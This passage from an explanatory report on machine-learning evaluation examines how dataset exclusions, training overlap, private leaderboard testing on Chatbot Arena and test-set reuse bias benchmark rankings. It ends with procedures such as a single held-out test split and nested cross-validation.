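Simple arithmetic limits how much an exclusion can do. Let $N$ be the number of datasets, $m$ the number excluded, and $w$ the share of the remaining datasets on which A beats B. In the most extreme case, A won all of the excluded datasets or none of them. The exclusion can therefore only change which method wins the majority if

$$\left|w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{m}{2(N-m)}$$

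| Exclusion | Win rates on the remaining datasets for which the winner could have changed |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (the example above) | 29% to 71% |
| 10 of TabArena's 51 (hypothetical) | 38% to 62% |
| 26 of TALENT's 300 | 45% to 55% |

These are outer limits, because leakage rarely determines the winner on every dataset it affects. If leakage raised a model's win rate on the 26 TALENT datasets by ten percentage points, the model's win rate on all 300 would rise by less than one point.

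### The TALENT exclusions

TALENT is the best benchmark for studying these exclusions because several teams have removed development datasets from it. Ye and colleagues kept 261 datasets after dropping 27 that were used to select checkpoints and 12 with many classes. TabICLv2's developers removed 26 development datasets but kept the 12 with many classes, leaving 274. Prior Labs used the same 274 datasets in *TabPFN-3* (2026) and again for TabPFN-3.5.

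The two totals therefore differ by 13 datasets. Twelve are the many-class ones, and the last is the difference between 27 and 26. The most likely reason for that difference is a borderline match, though this is a guess. Both teams had to match a list of TabPFN v2's development datasets against TALENT's, and they may have disagreed about a renamed dataset. This hardly matters for the ranking, because with 37 methods in the comparison, putting one dataset back could change a leading model's average rank by at most about 0.12.

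Ye and colleagues removed a possible advantage for TabPFN v2 by excluding the 27 checkpoint datasets. Excluding the 12 many-class datasets, however, favored the model, because it couldn't handle them directly and most of its rivals could. This second exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model does on the tables it was built for, but it limits the claim to those tables.

After Ye and colleagues excluded the 27 checkpoint datasets, TabPFN v2 had the best score on 25.1% of the remaining 261, compared with 13.7% for ModernNCA, a neural network that predicts from similar training rows, and 9.5% for CatBoost. The exclusion did not decide which model came first on this measure, because even if ModernNCA had won all 27, TabPFN v2 would have been best on 22.7% of the 288 datasets and ModernNCA on 21.8%.

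In the same study, Ye and colleagues also tested TabPFN v2 against four other methods on 18 datasets with at least 2,000 columns. It came fourth of the five with an average rank of 3.36, behind even logistic regression, a simple linear model, at 2.27. On 18 very large datasets, it was again fourth, at 3.97, while CatBoost led with 1.89. Including more tables of these kinds in a benchmark would have changed TabPFN v2's rank far more than the 27 checkpoint datasets could.

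#### Do the published TabICLv2 ranks cover 300 datasets or 274?

TabICLv2's developers report average ranks of 4.66 for their model, 5.11 for RealTabPFN-2.5 and 5.45 for TabPFN-2.5. These ranks should cover 274 datasets, because the developers write in the introduction to these results that they left out the development datasets for a fair comparison. The heading above the ranks refers to "all datasets", which could mean all 300.

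The team's significance tests support this reading. The tests check whether TabICLv2 beats its rivals on more than half of the datasets, and the reported p-value for regression is 0.0028. TALENT has 100 regression datasets, but no number of wins out of 100 gives that value, since 64 wins give 0.0033 and 65 give 0.0018. However, 62 wins out of 96 datasets would give 0.0028. Dropping ties could also have reduced the number of datasets, but two models rarely have exactly the same regression error.

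#### Why average ranks from different comparisons don't settle it

The obvious way to measure the effect of the exclusion is to rank the same methods on all 300 datasets and then on the 274. The main TALENT rankings for TabPFN v2, TabICLv2, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 all come after the exclusion, so a reader may be tempted to piece together a "before" figure from another table. This doesn't work, because an average rank depends on which rivals take part. Ignoring ties, a method's average rank is

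$$\text{average rank} = 1 + \sum_{\text{rivals } j} (\text{share of datasets on which } j \text{ beats it})$$

Each added competitor therefore worsens a model's average rank, even if it beats that model only occasionally. In its developers' own tests, the finished TabICLv2 had an average rank of 4.66 on TALENT against the usual competitors, and 5.41 when two versions from earlier stages of its training were added.

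Prior Labs gives a third figure for TabICLv2's average rank, 5.35 on the 274 datasets, compared with 2.95 for TabPFN-3.5 and 4.48 for TabPFN-3. The two new TabPFN models can't be the only reason this is 0.69 higher than 4.66. TabPFN-3.5 beats TabICLv2 on 80% of the datasets, so by the formula it alone should have raised TabICLv2's average rank by 0.8, and TabPFN-3 should have raised it further. Something else must have changed too, most likely the list of older rivals.

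Prior Labs also published a ranking on 337 datasets, which puts the 26 development datasets back and adds 37 tables from TALENT's extensions with larger and wider data. The average rank there is 2.13 for TabPFN-3.5 and 3.20 for TabPFN-3. Both are much better than on the 274 datasets, but this doesn't show a benefit from including development data. The larger comparison leaves out TabICLv2 and the older TabPFN models, which lack results on many of the added datasets, and removing those strong rivals automatically improves both averages. The only result common to both rankings is that TabPFN-3.5 is ahead of TabPFN-3.

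The win rate between two models doesn't depend on which other models are compared, so it can give a rough idea of how much excluding datasets matters. The table shows what the win rates on the 274 datasets would become on all 300 if the winner had lost or won all 26 excluded datasets.

| Comparison | Win rate on 274 datasets | On 300, if it lost all 26 | On 300, if it won all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
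| TabICLv2 against RealTabPFN-2.5 | 62% | 57% | 65% |
| TabICLv2 against TabPFN-2.5 | 65% | 59% | 68% |
| TabPFN-3.5 against TabICLv2 | 80% | 73% | 82% |

In all three comparisons, the same model would win regardless of the results on the excluded datasets. The exclusion could matter for closer pairs. On binary classification, for example, RealTabPFN-2.5 had an average accuracy rank of 4.82 and TabICLv2 had 4.98, so a handful of datasets could reverse their order.

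### How many datasets does a developer need to choose well?

The size of the bias on development datasets also depends on how many of them the developer used. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained a simplified version of TabPFN v2 more than 6,000 times, varying the model size, training settings and kind of synthetic data. They wanted to find the best configuration for each amount of computing power and predict how performance would improve with more of it.

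One experiment measured how far the choice of configuration overfits, using real datasets from TabArena with at most 500 columns and 10,000 rows. Each run held out one dataset and drew between 1 and 20 of the others at random. The best configuration for each computing budget was chosen on the drawn datasets, then scored on the held-out one. The gap between the two scores shows how over-optimistic the choice was. The experiment was repeated with different draws and held-out datasets.

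Hog and colleagues compared the gap with a noise level taken from the typical error of the curve they had fitted to the results. The gap shrank as they used more datasets. For log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, it fell to the noise level at 8 datasets. For ROC AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, it reached that level at 20 datasets, the largest number they tried.

These thresholds fit the earlier calculation, in which the bias from choosing a checkpoint falls with the square root of the number of datasets. They also suggest that 60 development datasets, as TabICLv2's developers used, are enough to keep the bias from a single round of choices small. That would help explain why excluding such datasets from a large benchmark might change little.

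Neither 8 nor 20 is necessarily a safe number. The noise level is the error of a fitted curve, so a bias below it can still be large enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Hog and colleagues measured one selection from a fixed set of runs, while model developers often return to the same datasets many times. The study also used simplified models based on TabPFN v2, so the thresholds could differ for other architectures.

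### Exclusions for training overlap

Evaluators may also exclude datasets because a model trained on them. Training on a dataset should in principle affect rankings more than selection leakage does, since the model has seen the labels, but the evidence varies widely between fields.

#### Biomedical tables

In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models on 94 public biomedical datasets, from health records to gene activity. Two of the leading models, RealTabPFN-2.5 and TabDPT, had been trained on real tables, which may have included some of these datasets.

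The top of the ranking is so close that almost any exclusion could reorder it.

| Model | Average rank on 94 datasets | Datasets with results |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 8.01 | 93 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 8.05 | 84 |
| TabM (a neural network trained on each table) | 8.17 | 94 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 8.25 | 83 |
| TabDPT | 8.37 | 94 |

Summed over 94 datasets, TabICLv2 ranks about 3.5 places ahead of RealTabPFN-2.5. Removing one dataset on which RealTabPFN-2.5 finished at least four places behind TabICLv2 would put RealTabPFN-2.5 first. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten best models, so a change of leader after an exclusion would be very weak evidence that the new leader is better.

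To judge the size of a typical shift, suppose that the difference between two models' ranks varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of $s$. If a benchmark removes $m$ of $N$ datasets at random, the average difference moves by roughly

$$s\sqrt{\frac{m}{N(N-m)}}$$

If the difference in rank between two models has a standard deviation of six places across datasets, a plausible assumption for 21 methods, removing ten of the 94 datasets at random would typically change the gap between their average ranks by 0.21. That is more than any gap between neighbours in the table. An exclusion needs to move a model by several times this amount before overlap with the development datasets becomes a better explanation than chance.

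TabPFN-2.5, the same model before its training on real tables, also serves as a control for RealTabPFN-2.5. If RealTabPFN-2.5 benefited greatly from overlap, it should have a large lead over TabPFN-2.5. Its lead is 0.2 places, which includes any legitimate gains from training on real data. Overlap on one or two datasets is still possible, but a large effect on the overall ranking is unlikely.

The last column of the table shows another, less deliberate form of exclusion. Foundation models ran out of computing resources on some of the larger and wider datasets, so those scores are missing. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues checked that the main trends in their ranking held both when they used only datasets with complete results and when they filled in the missing scores. Without such a check, a model could rank higher because it failed to run on datasets where it would have scored poorly.

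#### A model trained on 300,000 real tables

Leaving out a few datasets is harder when the training collection is very large. *FlexTab* (Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on about 300,000 real tables from public sources. The paper examined this collection for contamination, and the pattern of the model's scores across benchmarks offers a separate check. The table compares this model with TabICLv2, which was trained only on synthetic tables, and CatBoost, which is trained from scratch on each dataset. CARTE and TextTab contain many text columns, while TabArena and TALENT (in reduced versions here) consist mostly of numbers and categories.

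| Benchmark | FlexTab's average rank | TabICLv2's average rank | CatBoost's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARTE | 1.6 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| TextTab | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| TabArena, reduced | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| TALENT, reduced | 3.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

FlexTab trails TabICLv2 on TabArena and TALENT, whose datasets are all public, which would be surprising if overlap with public benchmarks explained its results. On the reduced TabArena, FlexTab's average accuracy was 87.1%, slightly below a random forest's 87.6%. Its large lead is on the text-heavy benchmarks, where TabICLv2 also does worse than CatBoost. FlexTab's ability to use text explains that lead more simply than overlap does.

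That argument is still indirect, because the training collection could overlap with CARTE and not with TabArena. A stronger test would split each benchmark into datasets with and without a match in the training collection, then check whether FlexTab's gap to a model trained on neither group is more favourable on the matched datasets. Comparing gaps is better than comparing scores because the matched datasets may be easier for every model.

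#### Time-series forecasting

The problem is worse in time-series forecasting, where foundation models learn from large collections of past measurements, such as electricity demand or share prices, and predict how a new series will continue. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the 401 datasets behind 22 such models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. A benchmark that excluded every dataset used in this way would have about 24 left.

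Teams often use the same dataset for different purposes. The developers of Lag-Llama and Timer trained their models on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it to test forecasts on supposedly unseen data. Ranking these four models on that dataset would favour Lag-Llama and Timer.

Dataset names don't reliably show whether datasets overlap. Meyer and colleagues found that a dataset called "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian electricity data with every value divided by 1,000, so a search for identical numbers would miss it. Another dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Distinct datasets can also look like duplicates. Two collections contain ride data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft. The developers of TiRex and Toto excluded a solar-power dataset as a precaution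 because its history ran through several collections.

Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which overlap between training and test data improved test scores by more than 50%, a much larger effect than the tabular evidence suggests. These cases probably overstate the typical benefit, because large effects are more likely to be noticed than small ones.

A time series benchmark can also leak when it shares no data with the training set. German share prices through 2020 include the crash at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A model trained on them can reproduce the crash when it is tested on American share prices from the same months. Excluding the German dataset from the benchmark wouldn't help, because it isn't in the benchmark. Evaluators would have to exclude test periods that overlap in time with the training data.

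### What an exclusion can't show

Excluding development datasets removes only those that developers have disclosed or others have identified. The list of 26 TALENT datasets covers the development of TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2. Prior Labs excluded the same 26 when it evaluated TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which made the results comparable with TabICLv2's, but a list made for earlier models doesn't identify the real datasets used to develop newer ones. For TabPFN-2.5, the company used its own validation suite. If the suite used to develop a later model includes TALENT datasets outside the 26, the remaining 274 still contain development data for that model.

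Readers can still estimate how much undisclosed use of the datasets would overturn a result. TabICLv2 beat RealTabPFN-2.5 on about 170 of the 274 datasets. An even split would be 137, so leakage would have to account for at least 33 of those wins. If leakage turned a loss into a win on one in ten leaked datasets, the developers would have needed to use 330 datasets, more than TALENT contains. For TabPFN-3.5 against TabICLv2, leakage would have to account for about 82 wins. No plausible amount of undisclosed tuning would overturn these two results, though it could overturn a lead of a few datasets.

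Random removals are also a weak test for leakage, even when the list of development datasets is complete. A model that wins 186 of TALENT's 300 datasets, or 62%, would win about 16 of 26 datasets drawn at random. To be unusual at the conventional 5% level, it would have to win at least 21 of the 26 development datasets, or 81%, compared with 60% of the other datasets. Leakage that raised the win rate by ten points would usually go unnoticed. If the ranking hardly changes after an exclusion, the bias may have been small or the test may have been too weak to find it.

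Excluding datasets also makes the remaining comparison less precise. Removing 26 of 300 datasets raises the standard error of a win rate near 50% only from 2.9 to 3.0 percentage points, but removing ten of TabArena's 51 would raise it from 7.0 to 7.8. With only the 24 or so time-series datasets that no model has trained on, it would be about 10 points. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least 15 of 24 datasets (62.5%) about 15% of the time. On 274 datasets, it would reach a 62% win rate by chance less than once in ten thousand comparisons.

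Small sets of datasets are also easier to cherry-pick. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that 46% of the forecasting models in a comparison could be made to look best by hand-picking just four test datasets. Choosing which datasets to exclude can bias a comparison in the same way. Whether a renamed or shortened copy of a development dataset counts as a match is often a judgement call, and a developer who decides after seeing the scores can pick the answer that helps their model.

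## What happens when leaderboard entrants can test many versions?

If developers can score many versions of a model and enter only the best on a public leaderboard, the published score will usually be too high, because the best of many scores is partly luck. A whole research field can do the same thing slowly, by testing thousands of ideas on one public test set and building on those that score well. The best evidence on a single entrant comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, while the best evidence on a whole field comes mostly from image recognition.

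### How Chatbot Arena ranks language models

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023 and now called Arena, compares models on prompts typed by its visitors rather than on a fixed list of questions. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula as the Elo ratings described earlier to predict how often one model beats another. A win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

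A score based on $n$ votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The leaderboard shows models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026).

### The 27 private versions before Llama 4

Developers can't memorise the test because new prompts arrive every day, but they can enter several unreleased versions under code names and publish only the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happened. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

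"The Leaderboard Illusion" collected 5,864 Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025 and identified private models by asking them who had trained them. It found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs on the main leaderboard. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts depend on the models' answers, which can be wrong. For instance, some experimental models from the Arena team named OpenAI as their developer.

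According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions and then published one model, which took second place. That entry differed from the Llama 4 model Meta released for download. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters.

#### How much private testing gains

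Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose versions have an average score of 1200. With 20 versions, the best one scored about 50 points above that average. The paper's summary of findings gives a higher figure, about 100 points for ten versions. In another simulation, a family of models with a lower average overtook a better family because its developer could choose among several versions, while the rival entered only one.

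They also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

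The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a confidence interval of about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a developer who published only the higher score would gain about 6. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference, though this is only one pair of models.

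### Why one side says 50 points and the other says 11

The operators of the leaderboard, then called LMArena, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case, simulated entering identical models many times.

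Singh and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that the versions really differ in quality. Let $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ be the spread of the versions' true scores and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ the standard error from a limited number of votes. The best of $N$ versions then scores above the average version by about

$$\kappa_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, as before. By the rule given earlier for the optimizer's curse, the share of this lead due to luck equals the share of the variance due to noise. The table applies this to 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

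| Spread of true scores (points) | Lead of the best version over the average | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

The first row is close to the operators' 11 points. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires a spread of about 26 points, in which case only about 3 of the 50 points come from luck. The operators' estimate therefore counts only the error in the published score, while Singh and colleagues also count the benefit of having more versions to choose from.

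The operators accept that this benefit exists but don't consider it a bias, because they think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. They also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily, by drawing scores from a bell curve. The revised paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, but the spread remains an assumption. Meta's unpublished scores for its 27 versions would help settle the matter.

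#### Is a real gain harmless?

Users benefit if a developer finds and releases a better model, but a ranking of developers' models also depends on who had the chance to search for one. Singh and colleagues argue that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The earlier experiments with test-tuned models showed that an advantage largely cancels out only when competitors share it. Letting every developer test many versions isn't enough to make the advantage shared, because large companies have more versions to enter.

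A version can also be better at winning votes without being better in general, as the customised Llama 4 entry suggests. Singh and colleagues tested a related possibility by training a model on data from the Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly changed (66.5% without Arena data and 65.9% with it). LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not appear in human votes. The experiment was about training rather than selection, but private testing also provides training data. When Cohere went from one private version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

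### What Arena allows now

After the dispute, the operators changed how they label scores but continued to allow private testing. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published in May, a score was provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. In September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced a "preliminary" tag for every model tested anonymously before release.

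As of late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets these rules:

- Developers may test multiple versions before release. The only stated limit is the system's capacity.
- Each version has an anonymous label and stays until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or until the developer withdraws it.
- Arena gives the result to the developer privately and removes the version.
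- If the developer later releases the model, its score stays preliminary until it has "enough" new votes. The policy no longer gives a number.

Developers of publicly available models have less freedom. Once testing starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. A developer who launches a model on Arena shortly before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. Arena removes the entry if the two differ, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

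Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Readers can tell from the preliminary tag that private testing took place, but the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many versions the developer tried.

New votes remove only the luck in a score, and they do so gradually if the private votes still count. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the luck remains, so an 11-point bias would fall to roughly 7 points. With 27,000 new votes, it would fall to about 1 point. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles in May 2026, which adds votes and should make scores settle faster. But even unlimited votes wouldn't remove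 the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ.

### How many hidden versions can a lead withstand?

Readers usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden versions it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence.

A lead's $z$-score is the lead divided by its standard error. If the developer tested one version, a lead with $z$ above 1.64 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time between equally good models. If the developer tested $k$ versions, a simple correction multiplies the chance probability by $k$. A lead with $z = 2.61$ has a chance probability of 0.45%, so the corrected probability stays under 5% for up to 11 hidden versions ($11 \times 0.45\% = 4.95\%$).

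This correction is cautious because versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related versions need the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. The top entry on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a lead with $z = 2.61$. Accounting for similarity raises the limit for that lead from 11 hidden versions to between 13 and 17 at the similarities they measured. When they also allowed for errors in the estimated inputs, the limit fell to eight at one of those similarities. This leaderboard ranks open models on fixed benchmarks and is separate from Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that its entrants tested 27 versions.

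Even if versions of a model give similar answers, the random errors in their final scores may be only moderately correlated. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and scored them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 maths problems). Across all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which the leaderboard uses to rank models. GSM8K counts for half of that average and contributes about 91% of its random variation, and the versions agreed less on maths. When Yang and Chen treated the 57 MMLU subjects as the random units instead of the questions, the correlation was 0.92, so the result depends heavily on which units one considers random.

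Hidden testing mattered for very few places on this leaderboard because most leads were already too small to distinguish from chance. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, and 391 of the leads were not significant even without correcting for hidden versions. The median $z$ across all pairs was 0.17.

### Is the top model really the best?

Even if every developer enters exactly one model, the top model may owe its place to luck, because its score is the highest of many. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how often this happens using data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across random redraws of the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time.

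The lowest figures are possible only if many models are nearly tied, because even a random pick from ten models would be right 10% of the time. A user then loses little accuracy by choosing the wrong winner. But a company that announces "the best model" based on that ranking is making a claim the data doesn't support.

The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single one. It uses a paired bootstrap version of a statistical method called Multiple Comparisons with the Best, which works roughly as follows:

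1. Score all models on the same prompts.
2. Draw a new set of prompts from the old ones, allowing repeats, and calculate every model's score on it. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. In each draw, find the largest change in the gap between any two models. Choose an allowance that this largest change exceeds in only 5% of draws.
4. Keep every model that trails the leader by no more than the allowance.

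Testing all models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models score 80% and 78.5% on 1,000 prompts, and on 10% of the prompts exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the gap is then about 1 point, compared with 1.8 points if each model had answered different prompts. If the margin of error, adjusted for all the comparisons being made, is 2.5 points, the 1.5-point gap falls within it, and both models stay in the set of those that could be best.

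On data modelled on six leaderboard tasks, the sets contained the true best model at least 95% of the time, but they were large, with 8 to 35 models. The method needs only each model's score on each prompt, so a leaderboard that keeps these scores can apply it without rerunning any model.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied a different method to real results from 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two entries shared the top score of 79.2%. The team repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed, ranked the entries again and measured how much higher the winner scored on that draw than on all 500 tasks. They drew fewer than 500 because the ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500, can fail when entries are nearly tied. After scaling the result back to 500 tasks, they concluded that the top score was 0.9 percentage points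 too high.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in the leading group. They used looser 80% intervals and a different rule for forming the group, so this number isn't directly comparable with the 8 to 35 in *The Leaderboard Lottery*. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

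To check the correction, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the chosen models on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A leaderboard can also have a clear winner. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) calculated a set of plausible winners for Chatbot Arena that contained only one model, a version of GPT-4o. Whether there is a clear winner depends on the leader's margin and the number of votes, both of which change as new models arrive.

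### When a whole field reuses one test set

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had been in use for about a decade when researchers began to ask whether the field had overfitted them. Developers could see which designs scored well and build on them, so the test images influenced new models even if each developer tested only a few versions. If this influence had inflated the scores, models should do worse on new images of the same kind.

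Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Years of reuse may have inflated the old scores, or the new images may have been harder.

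#### Evidence that the new images were harder

The stable order is consistent with both explanations, because an inflation shared by all models would also preserve it. The size of each model's drop is more informative. Models that scored higher on the old images, many of them newer, generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If reuse had caused the drop, we would expect newer models to lose more, since they came after more reuse.

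The effect of luck alone is also too small to explain the drop. At 76% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, and the best of a million only about 0.9 points above. In theory, developers who use each result to plan the next attempt can overfit much faster, so some organisers restrict the feedback they give on submissions.

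Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht and colleagues had asked crowd workers whether each image matched its label, and chose new images that workers recognised about as often as the old ones. But only a limited number of workers judged each image, so some unclear images looked clear by chance. The pool of new candidates contained more unclear images, so Recht and colleagues selected more of these by mistake. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

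Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner test, because the organisers usually split one collection of data at random into two test sets. Contestants see their scores on the public test set throughout the competition. The private test set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although contestants had submitted many times.

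Later studies of other benchmarks found much the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found no sign of overfitting from years of reuse. Accuracy fell on other kinds of text, such as Reddit posts. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*, recovered 50,000 handwritten digits left out of the MNIST benchmark's test set. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of methods remained broadly reliable.

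#### Evidence that reuse did some harm

In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels for the ImageNet validation images. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the reported progress therefore came from matching peculiarities of the original labels, such as the choice of one label for an image with several objects. A new test set labelled in the same way can miss this kind of overfitting because its labels have the same peculiarities.

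Test-set reuse may also account for some of the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues couldn't explain. The Kaggle result is reassuring about competitions that last a few months, but it doesn't cover a decade of published work on one dataset.

On balance, harder images explain most of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set, and reuse of the original test set explains at most a small part. Reuse may have had little effect because the models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers agree on far more images than their accuracies alone would imply. Picking the best of many similar models benefits less from chance than picking the best of many independent ones, as with related versions of a language model.

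ImageNet's large test set also protected it, but many current benchmarks for language models are much smaller. A score of 79% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 1.8 points, almost ten times that of an ImageNet score. If models are equally similar on both benchmarks, an equally long search can inflate the best score by chance almost ten times as much on SWE-bench Verified.

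## How can authors keep a single comparison fair?

Authors cannot undo years of test-set reuse by others, but they control how they choose and score the methods in their own papers. The rules below keep a comparison fair only if authors apply them to every method, including the baselines they hope to beat.

### Scoring the test set once

Suppose an author has 10,000 labelled rows and wants to compare a new method with three baselines.

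1. Set aside 2,000 rows as the test set. Before training anything, fix the metric and the number of configurations each method may try.
2. Split the other 8,000 rows again, into 6,400 for training and 1,600 for validation.
3. Train every configuration of every method on the 6,400 rows and score it on the 1,600.
4. For each method, keep the configuration with the best validation score.
5. Retrain that configuration on all 8,000 rows.
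6. Score the retrained model once on the 2,000 test rows and report the result.

Zhang and Zhao split their data in these proportions when they corrected their AutoML comparison. Fixing the metric in advance matters because a different metric can produce a different winner. Roth found that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets.

Step 5 is easy to forget. Without it, a method would learn from a fifth fewer rows than a rival that trains on everything. In Zhang and Zhao's corrected run, retraining raised their system's share of wins by 7.7 percentage points. No validation rows remain for early stopping at this stage, so an author whose method uses it can reuse the number of training steps that worked best in step 4.

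Scoring the test set once means that no later decision depends on the score. Zhang and Zhao's mistake was in one variable, which held the test split instead of a validation split. They advise authors to trace the evaluation data through the search code and check which decisions depend on numbers computed from it. Roth proposes a stricter safeguard, a programming tool that blocks scoring the same test set twice in one session. An author who finds a bug after scoring still has to fix it, but should then rerun every affected method and report how often they scored the test set.

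### Nested cross-validation

On a small dataset, a single split gives noisy scores. Nested cross-validation uses each row as test data once and still keeps the tuning inside the training rows. With 1,000 rows, five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 configurations, it works like this:

1. Divide the rows into five outer folds of 200 and hold one out as test data.
2. Divide the remaining 800 rows into four inner folds of 200.
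3. Train each configuration four times, each time on 600 rows, and score it on the inner fold left out. Average its four scores. This takes 80 fits.
4. Retrain the configuration with the best average on all 800 rows, which takes one fit.
5. Score that model on the 200 test rows.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, starting each search afresh, and average the five test scores.

The total is $5 \times 4 \times 20 = 400$ inner fits plus 5 refits. The flat shortcut described earlier needs only 100 fits with the same five folds.

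The five searches may pick different configurations, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search, rather than how well one particular model works. To get a model to use, the author runs the inner search once more on all 1,000 rows.

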